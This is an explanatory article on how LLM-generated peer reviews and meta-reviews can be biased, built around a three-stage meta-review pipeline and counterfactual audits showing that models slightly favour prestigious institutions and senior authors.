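# Bias and harm in LLM-generated peer reviews and meta-reviews, and why decomposed pipelines do not remove them

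## What is a generated meta-review, and how does a decomposed pipeline write one?

A meta-review condenses several reviews of the same item into one. At a scientific conference, the item is a research paper, and the meta-review usually recommends accepting or rejecting it. The short summary above hundreds of customer reviews on a shopping or travel site is similar. Large language models (LLMs), programs that write and judge text after training on large amounts of it, can now produce both kinds of summary, as well as the underlying reviews. A generated review is an evaluation of one paper or product written entirely by an LLM, whereas an LLM-assisted review has a human author who used an LLM for part of the work.

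The simplest way to generate a meta-review is to paste all the reviews into one LLM prompt and ask for a summary. A decomposed pipeline instead splits the writing into stages, each a separate LLM call whose output feeds the next. Developers build such pipelines partly to keep the result grounded, meaning that a reader can trace every statement to the source text. This makes the text easier to check but does not ensure that it is fair to authors, sellers and customers. Most research on this fairness concerns scientific papers.

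### Peer review and customer reviews

Peer review is the evaluation of research by other researchers in the same field, usually before publication. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where conferences organise peer review on a fixed calendar. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes the usual process, in which each paper gets three or four reviews, with text and scores, from people whose expertise and preferences fit the topic. The authors reply in a rebuttal and discuss the paper with the reviewers. An area chair, typically a senior researcher, then reads the reviews, writes the meta-review and recommends a decision to the program committee. Reviewers see the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review, which is the rule at the large machine learning conferences.

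The volume of papers strains this arrangement. The AAAI conference, a large general meeting on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers needed over 28,000 committee members to handle them, nearly three times the previous number.

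A meta-review is harder to write than a summary of customer reviews. Zeng, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific Opinion Summarization*, point out that a product summary presents the most prominent opinion, while a paper's meta-review has to weigh differing opinions against each other and justify a decision. Counting votes is not enough, because one reviewer who has found a real error can outweigh three who missed it. Li, Lau and Hovy (2024), in *A Sentiment Consolidation Framework for Meta-Review Generation*, examined PeerSum, a collection of reviews and meta-reviews from machine learning conferences, and found that the decision differed from the majority of the reviewers' ratings for 23.7% of the papers.

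Human area chairs do not always do this job well either. When three annotators rated human-written meta-reviews for Zeng and colleagues, only 20.7% of the texts discussed both the paper's strengths and weaknesses and where the reviewers agreed or disagreed. Human-written meta-reviews are therefore an unreliable standard for judging generated ones, although many studies use them that way.

### Bias and harmful content

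Bias here is a systematic difference in evaluation caused by something that should count less or not at all. It covers two distinct problems.

Bias can mean unfairness to people, such as giving the same paper a lower score when its author works at a little-known university. It can also mean distorted judgement of content, where the evaluation gives the wrong weight to parts of the work, for instance by treating a missing detail in an appendix as seriously as a flaw in the main argument. This may lead to bad decisions even when it affects all authors equally. Sometimes the two occur together. A model that marks down unidiomatic English misjudges the science, and this mostly harms people who write in a second language.

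Harmful content is text that demeans, falsely accuses or seriously misleads. An LLM can invent it or copy it from a source. Grounding helps only against invention, because if a review makes a false charge of plagiarism and the meta-review repeats it, the sources do support the charge.

### The three stages, with an example

Li, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules*, built a pipeline that makes a good case study, because they published their prompts and tested the system on research papers, sports shoes and hotels. It has three stages: aspect identification, opinion consolidation and meta-review synthesis. An aspect is a topic on which reviewers of that sort of item tend to comment. For papers there are five:

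- Novelty: how original the idea is, and how clearly the paper places it against existing work.
- Soundness: how well the experiments or the theory support the claims.
- Clarity: how readable the text is, and whether it gives enough detail to reproduce the work.
- Advancement: how much the contribution matters to the field.
- Compliance: whether the paper fits the venue and meets its ethical and publication rules.

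Suppose a paper proposes to find leaks in water pipes from sound recordings, using a model trained in other cities. These three reviews and the outputs that follow are invented for illustration.

- Review 1: "Training on recordings from other cities is new to me. The paper is easy to follow. The experiments cover four cities and look convincing."
- Review 2: "Well written. The method is a modest extension of earlier work on machine noise. I would like to see error bars."
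- Review 3: "Some test recordings also appear in the training data, so the main result cannot be trusted. Section 3 is hard to follow, and the authors should find a native speaker."

In **aspect identification**, the LLM receives one review and the definition of one aspect, and is told to copy out every fragment that concerns the aspect, or to output a fixed phrase if there is none. A fragment can span several sentences and can go under more than one aspect. The pipeline repeats this for every review and every aspect, then pools the fragments by aspect. Formally, the reviews R and the aspects a₁, a₂, … yield one cluster of fragments Cⱼ for each aspect aⱼ. A paper in the test data comes with about 15 reviews and discussion comments, so five aspects require about 75 calls in this stage alone. A pair of shoes with 382 reviews and ten aspects requires more than 3,800. The calls are independent,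 so they can run in parallel.

**Opinion consolidation.** The LLM writes a short summary oⱼ of each cluster Cⱼ. The prompt template contains only the fragments and an instruction to summarise them concisely, with no field for the reviewer's rating or for who wrote each fragment. For the leak-detection paper, the first two stages might produce the output below. The review numbers are included for the reader and do not appear in the prompt.

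| Aspect | Fragments after aspect identification | Summary after opinion consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | "Training on recordings from other cities is new to me" (review 1); "a modest extension of earlier work on machine noise" (review 2) | Opinions on novelty differ: training on other cities may be new, but the method extends earlier work only modestly. |
| Soundness | "The experiments cover four cities and look convincing" (review 1); "I would like to see error bars" (review 2); "Some test recordings also appear in the training data, so the main result cannot be trusted" (review 3) | The experiments cover four cities, but error bars are missing and the training and test data overlap. |
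| Clarity | "The paper is easy to follow" (review 1); "Well written" (review 2); "Section 3 is hard to follow, and the authors should find a native speaker" (review 3) | The paper is mostly well written, though Section 3 is hard to follow and the English needs checking. |
| Advancement, compliance | none | none |

**Meta-review synthesis.** The LLM now gets the summaries o₁, o₂, … and writes the final text, with the instruction to be concise and to cover every aspect mentioned. The original reviews are no longer in the prompt. The result could read:

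> The paper detects leaks with a model trained on data from other cities, a moderately novel idea. The experiments cover four cities but lack error bars, and the training and test data overlap. The paper is generally well written, although Section 3 and the English need work.

Every clause here can be traced to a reviewer. But an objection that the third reviewer thinks invalidates the main result appears beside a request for error bars, as if the two were about equally serious. There is no verdict because the synthesis prompt has no instruction to give one.

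For hotels and shoes, the prompts contain only instructions. For papers, the first two stages also get worked examples, which help the model follow the output format. Some of these examples demonstrate the task poorly. In the novelty prompt, the sample input is about a method for correcting classifiers, but the sample fragments praise a "routing mechanism" that isn't in the input. In the consolidation prompt, one sample cluster includes a reviewer's doubt about how much the paper will contribute to its field and a request to reflect on the method's limitations. The sample summary omits both, adds that all reviewers find the approach interesting, and recommends acceptance, though no fragment does. Li and colleagues note that they did not optimise the prompts, and it is unknown how much these examples affect the output. A staged design does not prevent mistakes in the instructions, but it makes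 them easy to find.

### Data, competitors and measures

The three test sets differ in size and in where their reference summaries come from.

| | Research papers | Sports shoes | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | PeerSum | AmaSum (shoes only) | SPACE |
| Items in the test set | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Average reviews per item | 14.9 | 381.8 | 100 |
| Aspects | 5 | 10, such as durability, traction, size and fit | 6, such as cleanliness, food and service |
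| Source of the reference summary | Meta-reviews from OpenReview, a peer-review platform | Professional product-review sites | Annotators hired for the purpose |

Li and colleagues ran the pipeline with OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. All three models date from 2024 and are now several generations old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how a current model would score.

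The comparison systems isolate different parts of the idea. *Naive aspect-aware prompting* puts all aspect definitions and all reviews into one prompt, without stages. *Chunk-wise decomposition* has stages but no aspects: the LLM summarises portions of the input and then summarises the summaries. In *automatic decomposition*, the LLM writes its own list of steps and then follows them one by one. The comparison also includes a fine-tuned version of the small Llama model and the best published systems for each domain, including HIRO, which sorts review sentences into a learned hierarchy and has an LLM write from the most frequent branches.

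Three automatic measures carry most of the argument.

*Aspect coverage* compares the set of aspects S discussed in the source reviews with the set G discussed in the generated meta-review. Precision P is the share of G that is also in S, recall R is the share of S that is also in G, and the score is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). In the invented example, S contains novelty, soundness and clarity. A meta-review that omits only novelty would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.8. Li and colleagues used the pipeline's own aspect identification module to detect the aspects in both texts, so the evaluation is not independent of the pipeline.

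*AlignScore* is a fine-tuned model's estimate of how closely the information in one text agrees with that in another. Here the model compares the meta-review with the source reviews and, separately, with the reference summary.

*G-Eval* is a prompt that gives GPT-4o the source reviews and the meta-review and has it estimate, as a single decimal, the share of opinions in the meta-review that the sources clearly support. In the runs where GPT-4o also powers the pipeline, the same model writes and grades the meta-review.

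The study also reports ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap with the reference. None of the four metrics measures differences in how the meta-review treats authors or groups of customers.

### What the tests found

The table gives aspect coverage, G-Eval and AlignScore against the source reviews, in that order, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every system except HIRO uses the large Llama model unless its row names another. For HIRO, Li and colleagues scored summaries that its developers had already released.

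| System | Research papers | Sports shoes | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage pipeline | 0.97 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.88 / 0.79 |
| Three-stage pipeline with GPT-4o | 0.95 / 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.87 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.81 |
| Chunk-wise decomposition | 0.84 / 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.88 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.84 / 0.65 |
| Naive aspect-aware prompting | 0.72 / 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.44 |
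| Automatic decomposition | 0.59 / 0.31 / 0.51 | 0.31 / 0.28 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.38 / 0.70 |
| Sentiment consolidation with GPT-4o | 0.96 / 0.75 / 0.72 | – | – |
| HIRO | – | 0.54 / 0.35 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.62 / 0.83 |

The pipeline has the best coverage in every domain, most clearly on shoes, where there are many reviews and ten aspects to track. For papers, it leads the best earlier method by only 0.01. The results for support in the sources are mixed. HIRO has the highest AlignScore on hotels. On shoes, chunk-wise decomposition gets a slightly better G-Eval score than the pipeline but a much worse AlignScore, so the two measures of faithfulness rank the two systems differently. An ablation, a test that removes one part at a time, suggests that consolidation is the most important stage. Without it, coverage on hotels fell from 0.99 to 0.55.

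Li and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare meta-reviews for ten randomly chosen items in each domain. The crowdworkers saw the source reviews and two meta-reviews, one from the pipeline with the large Llama model and one from a competitor. Three people judged each pair and could call a tie, and the majority decided the result. For papers, the judges had to be doctoral students in computer science or engineering. For shoes and hotels, the judges saw only a fifth of the source reviews, to keep the work manageable.

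The judges preferred the pipeline's text overall to the human-written references for eight of ten papers, nine of ten shoes and all ten hotels, although they found its coverage better for only three of the hotels. The pipeline also beat chunk-wise and automatic decomposition in every domain.

The pipeline did worse in other comparisons. For papers, the judges preferred it to naive aspect-aware prompting in one case of ten, and never to the earlier sentiment consolidation method. For shoes, they preferred it to the naive prompt in four of ten. But the naive prompt had a far lower automatic coverage score than the pipeline. That score relies on the pipeline's own module, so it may favour the pipeline's way of mentioning aspects, though the study does not test that.

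Each domain had only ten items, so eight wins out of ten are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true preference rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. The judges also agreed only modestly on shoes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human tests support the claim that these meta-reviews read at least as well as typical human ones, but they give little reason to think that three stages beat one good prompt for papers.

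### What the design offers, and its stated limits

The stronger argument for the pipeline is that its intermediate outputs are useful to readers and writers. A reader who doubts a sentence in the meta-review can trace it to the aspect summary behind it, and then to the fragments and the reviews. People can also use these outputs to write meta-reviews themselves. In a small experiment, five crowdworkers wrote meta-reviews of ten hotels with different kinds of help. Those who had the pipeline's intermediate outputs finished 14.7% faster on average, and other crowdworkers preferred the resulting texts twice as often as texts written with no help or with the steps from automatic decomposition.

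Li and colleagues acknowledge that the aspects are fixed in advance, that all experiments are in English, and that the synthesis stage aims to cover every aspect regardless of its importance. They argue that filtering aspects by frequency would be easy but unsuitable for papers, because reviewers comment on advancement more often than on novelty (25% versus 14% of opinions) although both matter equally. They also state that the approach does not explicitly address biased or harmful content, even though it aims to keep meta-reviews grounded in the original reviews. The pipeline has no stage for detecting such content, and the experiments do not measure it.

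### Earlier staged methods and live use

Before LLMs, research on product reviews already divided the work into finding the aspects discussed, classifying the opinion on each, and writing the summary. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues applied a similar approach to reviews of papers, using GPT-3.5. Their method extracts and ranks the opinions in each review, lists the paper's main strengths and weaknesses, lists the points of consensus and controversy, and then drafts a meta-review to fit a decision that it receives as input. The LLM then checks whether the draft covers the main strengths and weaknesses, covers the main agreements and disputes, contradicts the reviewers, and supports the decision, and it revises the draft after each check.

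On 50 borderline papers, annotators found the recommendation clear and consistent with the comments in 84% of the revised texts, compared with 48% of the first drafts. The share without hallucinations (statements that the sources do not support) rose only from 74% to 79%. Having the model check its own work against a checklist thus improved the structure of the text much more than its truthfulness. The checklist has no question about fairness or tone.

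The 2024 method by Li, Lau and Hovy is the direct forerunner of the three-stage pipeline. It has five steps. The model first extracts the judgements from reviews and discussions, then labels each one with its aspect, its polarity and how well the reviewer justified it. It then sorts the judgements by aspect, writes a mini-summary for each aspect, and combines these into the meta-review. The later pipeline has no label for justification. With GPT-4, the share of opinions whose polarity matched what the source judgements implied rose from 50% with a plain prompt to 57% with this method. GPT-4 also supplied the expected polarity, so the gain partly reflects agreement between GPT-4's own outputs. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead feeds in the reviews one at a time and checks for conflicts at each step.

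Staged systems have since moved into live use, at least for reviews. At AAAI-26 (reviewed August to November 2025), each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled generated review alongside the human ones. Biswas and colleagues' system examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), drafted a review, checked its own draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. The reviews gave no scores or recommendations, but area chairs could read them when making their own recommendations. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this deployment the largest to date.

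### How common LLM-written reviews have become

Far more LLM text enters peer review unannounced. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, classified 15,899 reviews (21%) at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as fully AI-generated. That share depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's tool with a rival method on a sample of about 600 papers from the same conference. Pangram's tool labelled 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human text refined by an LLM, while the rival method labelled 5% and 61%. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) also argues that the 21% may include many reviews of mixed authorship. Both detectors, however, classified fewer than half of the reviews as purely human (44% for Pangram's tool and 34% for the rival method).

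Bans have limited effect. At ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers working under a no-LLM rule admitted to using an LLM (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The organisers sent out watermarked PDFs to detect LLM use, but flagged only about 1% of all reviews as violations (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*).

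Area chairs appear to rely on LLMs more than reviewers do. Sharma and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text at ICLR 2025 came from an LLM, and counted a text as LLM-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. By that measure, about 27% of reviews and up to 49% of meta-reviews were LLM-assisted.

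## Does knowing who wrote a paper change an LLM's review?

In most experiments, knowing who wrote a paper changes an LLM's review, but usually not by much. LLMs tend to rate the same paper slightly higher when the prompt names a famous university or an author with many publications. The average effect of a famous university is often less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, so it matters mainly for borderline papers. The effect of an author's gender varies by model. A statement that AI did all the research lowers ratings more clearly.

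An LLM can see the authors' names in single-blind review, which many journals use, and whenever a reviewer gives it a copy of the paper with the title page intact.

### How a counterfactual audit works

Comparing the average scores of two groups of authors cannot show whether their names affected the scores. In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026), ChatGPT scored 89,744 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment without any information about the authors. Papers with a male first author still scored slightly higher in most fields. The names cannot have caused this gap, which may come from differences in topic, method or team structure.

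Finding no gap is just as hard to interpret. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), an LLM read finance and accounting papers with their title pages. Recorded author characteristics, such as university and earlier publications in top journals, did not explain the information in its scores. But authors at different universities write different papers, so such a comparison can miss an effect of the name itself.

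A counterfactual audit avoids the problem by changing only one attribute. Let p be the paper and m the information about its author. The LLM produces a rating r and comments c with probability P(r, c | p, m). The researcher runs the model on p twice, once with m and once with an altered version m′. Quality, topic and style are the same in both runs, so a difference between the ratings can be attributed to the changed attribute.

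The design comes from hiring studies, in which researchers send employers equivalent applications under different names. The applications are not identical because an employer would notice the same CV arriving twice. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an LLM has no memory of earlier calls, so researchers can submit one manuscript thousands of times with different authors.

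A difference between reviews can be read as causal only if the attribute of interest is all that changed. This is hard to achieve because a name can suggest gender, ethnicity and nationality at once. The difference must also exceed the ordinary variation between reviews of an unchanged paper, since random sampling and trivial changes to the prompt shift ratings.

### Hard and soft ratings

LLM reviewers usually give a whole-number rating, which can hide small shifts in the model's output. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, therefore used two measures. The hard rating r̂ is the number in the model's most probable output, and ĉ stands for the review comments that go with it:

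(r̂, ĉ) = argmax P(r, c | p, m)

In practice, the model approximates this by choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step. The soft rating keeps the comments ĉ fixed and averages over all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

soft rating = Σ i · P(i | ĉ, p, m), for i = 1 to 10

Suppose an LLM reviews the leak-detection paper from the previous section twice, with a different university in each prompt. The probabilities here are invented, and all other ratings have a probability of zero.

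| University in the prompt | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6 | 6.20 |
| Lower-ranked | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 5.80 |

In both versions, 6 is the most probable rating, so the hard ratings are the same. The soft ratings differ by 0.4 points because the model gives more probability to a 7 in one version and to a 5 in the other.

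A high soft win rate can also reflect very small differences in score. If the lower-ranked version had probabilities of 0.10, 0.61 and 0.29, its soft rating would be 6.19. A study that counts how often each university gets the higher rating would still record a win for the higher-ranked one.

### Nine models and sixteen institutions

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, twelve from each of 21 sub-fields, half accepted and half rejected. In each prompt, they included the full paper and one invented author, and asked for a brief and very critical review with a rating from 1 to 10. The author worked at one of eight higher-ranked institutions, such as MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, or one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as the universities of Rostock and Lagos. Every institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so each paper had 16 versions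 per group and 256 comparisons between the groups.

The nine models date from mid-2024 to early 2025. Macharla Vasu and colleagues state that all of them came out before the ICLR 2025 submission deadline in autumn 2024, but the DeepSeek R1 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite came out later, and their training data may have included some of the papers. This would not by itself explain a difference between a model's reviews of two versions of the same paper.

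The table covers the accepted papers. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons in which the higher-ranked institution got the better rating, the percentage in which the lower-ranked one did, and the percentage of ties. The study has no soft ratings for Gemini or GPT-4o Mini.

| Model | Hard rating: higher / lower / tie | Soft rating: higher / lower / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | – |
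| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5 | – |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 / 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 / 76.9 | 52.8 / 44.5 / 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 / 77.8 | 53.0 / 44.1 / 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 / 95.5 | 52.1 / 35.4 / 12.5 |
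| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked institutions, on rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and the preference was statistically significant for each model.

The contrast between the two measures is clearest for Ministral 8B, which favoured the higher-ranked institution in 4.3% of hard comparisons but 68.6% of soft ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues see this as a hidden bias, which later training may mask without removing. But the difference comes almost entirely from ties in the hard comparisons. When ties are excluded, the higher-ranked institution won 74% of the hard comparisons and 72% of the soft ones. For five of the seven models with both measures, this share is lower for the soft ratings. Soft ratings therefore reveal a preference in many cases where whole-number ratings tie, but they do not show that the hidden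 preference is stronger than the visible one.

The study reports how often ratings differ but not the average size of the difference. A rough estimate is possible for the hard ratings, because the two ratings in the published examples almost always differ by exactly one point. If that holds throughout, the average advantage of a higher-ranked institution on accepted papers ranges from less than 0.01 points for the two Llama 3.1 models to 0.18 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

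The authors' names changed with the country, so part of the effect could be due to nationality or ethnicity. An author at MIT was called Liam Smith or Olivia Johnson, while one at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe was called Tatenda Moyo or Tariro Ndlovu. But authors at Rostock had the same German names as those at TU Munich, and authors at Savannah State University had the same American names as those at MIT. Rostock and Savannah State still had lower win rates than every higher-ranked institution in all nine models, so nationality may add to the effect but cannot explain all of it.

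### From ratings to decisions and reasons

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether these differences would change decisions. They had four of the models rate the papers without an author, and used these ratings and the conference's 31.7% acceptance rate to set an acceptance threshold. They then added an author and counted the papers that crossed the threshold.

QwQ 32B changed 21.4% of rejections to acceptances when the paper listed an author at a higher-ranked institution, and 17.5% when the author was at a lower-ranked one. The effect of prestige is the difference, about 4 percentage points. Most of the changes must come from listing any author, or from the instability of the ratings. Across the four models, rejected papers moved up more often with a higher-ranked institution than with a lower-ranked one, by 2 to 6 percentage points, and accepted papers moved down less often, by 4 to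 7 points.

Some of the generated text mentions the university. In one review, Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". QwQ, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". In another case, it wrote that Savannah State might not be a top institution, "but that shouldn't affect the review", and gave the paper a 7, while the version from Tsinghua got an 8.

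The effect was occasionally reversed. QwQ's reasoning about one paper attributed to Savannah State included the suggestion that it may have been the authors' first submission to a leading conference. QwQ rated that version 8, and rated the same paper 7 when it was attributed to MIT. Macharla Vasu and colleagues present these passages as illustrations and don't report how often they occur. The passages show that a model's reasoning can refer to the university, but not that the university determined the rating in each case.

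Information about the author's career often had a larger effect than the university. For an author at a higher-ranked institution, GPT-4o Mini rated 42.9% of accepted papers higher when the author had 100 publications at top venues than when the author had none, and rated none lower. On the same papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate in 41.3% of cases and the undergraduate in 4.8%, while Llama 3.1 70B showed no preference for seniority.

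The model received the full paper in every version, so a good record added no evidence about what the paper itself had achieved, even though such a record might seem a legitimate reason to expect good work.

Gender had no consistent effect. On accepted papers from MIT, QwQ favoured women's names in 18.0% of comparisons and men's in 12.2%, while Gemini slightly favoured men's names (14.7% versus 12.5%). The effect of geography also varied by model in a related task. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had LLMs choose who should get access to academic material. Three large proprietary models favoured people from the Global South, and two small open ones favoured people from the Global North.

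### A simulated journal

Howell and colleagues tested fewer papers and only one model, but ran far more repetitions. They used the July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and ten articles published in early 2025 in PNAS, a leading multidisciplinary journal. They prompted the model separately as an editor, who scored the paper and could reject it without review, and as a specialist reviewer, who scored it, commented on it and recommended a decision.

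The invented authors had 40 different names and worked at four American universities: Harvard, Stanford, and two less prestigious public universities in the same two states, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus. Names and universities varied independently, so a difference between universities could not come from the names. The experiment produced 402,500 responses across five prompts, with 50 repetitions of every combination and 500 additional responses per prompt with no author given.

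Even with the names removed, GPT-4o Mini could identify who wrote six of the ten articles, because earlier versions or media reports were in its training data. Howell and colleagues changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors.

The reviewer recommended rejection less often when the prompt showed an author, by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, a quarter of the average rejection rate of 6.7%. This difference could be due to chance despite the size of the experiment, because the estimate depends on only 500 responses without an author. Of those, 8.2% recommended rejection, and sampling error alone gives that share a standard error of about 1.2 points. The study reports a standard error of only 0.35 points for the effect, probably because its method groups responses by author name and treats all 500 anonymous ones as a single group.

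The comparison between universities is much firmer, with tens of thousands of responses on each side. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The drop in the editor's score was 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences. All three drops remained significant after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs many tests.

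The evidence on rejections is weaker. The less prestigious universities raised the reviewer's rejection rate by 0.5 points, which was only just significant (p = 0.045). Gender and race changed no score by more than about 0.3% overall. However, a less prestigious university harmed women more than men, lowering women's scores by a further 0.6% and raising their rejection rate by a further 1.6 points. This result also remained significant after correction.

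All ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers, but did not test any. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether the model is more or less biased than human reviewers, who also favour prestigious authors.

To investigate the cause, Howell and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano from April 2025, to generate 8,000 CVs for the same combinations of name, university and field. The CVs for Harvard and Stanford listed more publications and citations and were far more likely to include tenure, a permanent academic post. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. A model that has learned such exaggerated associations may also associate Harvard with better work.

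This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the model that wrote the CVs was not the one that reviewed the papers. Strong associations in the CVs also did not always lead to biased reviews. In the CVs, 31.1% of the women had tenure, compared with 54.6% of the men, yet gender had little overall effect on the review scores.

### CVs and famous names

*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) used abstracts from five fields instead of full papers. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released between December 2023 and mid-2024, scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria.

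The models scored each of 500 abstracts with only the first author's name, with an impressive invented CV, and with a weak one. They scored another 1,000 abstracts both with no author named and with a famous researcher from the field named as the author. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them.

Scores from Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, generally changed least. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more susceptible because they contain more information about authors and institutions. The hard ratings from Macharla Vasu and colleagues do not support this as a general rule, since Llama 3.1 70B showed no larger preference on accepted papers than the 8B version.

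The size of these effects is uncertain because the detailed analysis uses only abstracts with extreme scores. Many abstracts already had the highest possible score and could not rise, so the analysis of strong CVs and famous names covers only the lowest-scoring tenth of the abstracts, and that of weak CVs only the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average when anything disturbs the measurement, a pattern called regression to the mean, so low scores would rise and high scores would fall even if the CV were irrelevant.

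Repeating a prompt gave identical scores, which rules out random sampling as the cause of the score changes. Simply adding text to the prompt could still have changed the scores, whatever the text said. A neutral CV, or an unknown name in place of a famous one, would have tested this, but the experiments included neither.

### Why one audit found no prestige effect

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, concluded that the authors' identity did not influence scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B (January 2025) and Pixtral-Large (November 2024) reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. The papers appeared with no authors, with authors at highly ranked universities, or with authors at fictitious universities whose names would suit a small institution. Each score, on a scale from 1 to 10, is the average of three runs.

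| Model | No author | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Both models gave the low-prestige versions the lowest scores. The gaps between high and low prestige are 0.06 and 0.05 points, or less than 1% of the score. Both gaps are about the size of the effect that Howell and colleagues found significant with 80,000 responses per prompt, and they lie within the range estimated above for the nine models in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues.

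Alharbi reports significance tests for author identity only on whether the models found errors planted in 55 of the manuscripts, not on the review scores. Identity made no significant difference to whether the models found the errors. The score data are stronger evidence against a large effect of prestige than against a small one.

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from how they measure bias. A win rate counts a difference of 0.01 points the same as a difference of two points, so it can make a slight but consistent preference look large. The difference in average scores shows how small the preference is, but can hide how consistently it favours the same side.

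Differences in design may also have contributed. Fictitious universities have no reputation, and Alharbi acknowledges that they test unfamiliarity more than low standing. The two models also barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. When they saw only the text, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. A reviewer that gives nearly every paper a 7 has little room to favour anyone, so the absence of a large prestige effect is weak evidence of fairness.

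All the models that reviewed papers in these audits came out by early 2025. Evidence on newer models comes from a related task, recommending papers. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested eight LLMs, including two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing only the signs of authority, such as the venue or the institution, changed 39.2% of the recommendations. The venue had a larger effect than the institution.

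This percentage does not apply to review scores. The models saw titles and abstracts instead of full papers, and when they choose from a list, a slight preference can change which paper they pick. The result still suggests that newer models respond to prestige.

### Statements about AI use

Conferences now ask authors to disclose how they used AI, and this disclosure is another detail that could lead an LLM reviewer to treat identical research differently. From 2027, every ICLR submission must include a section on AI use. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of this section.

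They wrote nine statements, most of them modelled on real ones. One said that the authors had used no AI. Others said that AI had helped with writing, code or research, or that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme said that AI had produced the entire paper.

The experiment ran in October and November 2026 with six AI reviewers that were current at the time. Five were LLMs, three from Google (Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5). The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which outputs a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Each reviewer rated each of its assigned versions twice, for a total of 23,652 reviews.

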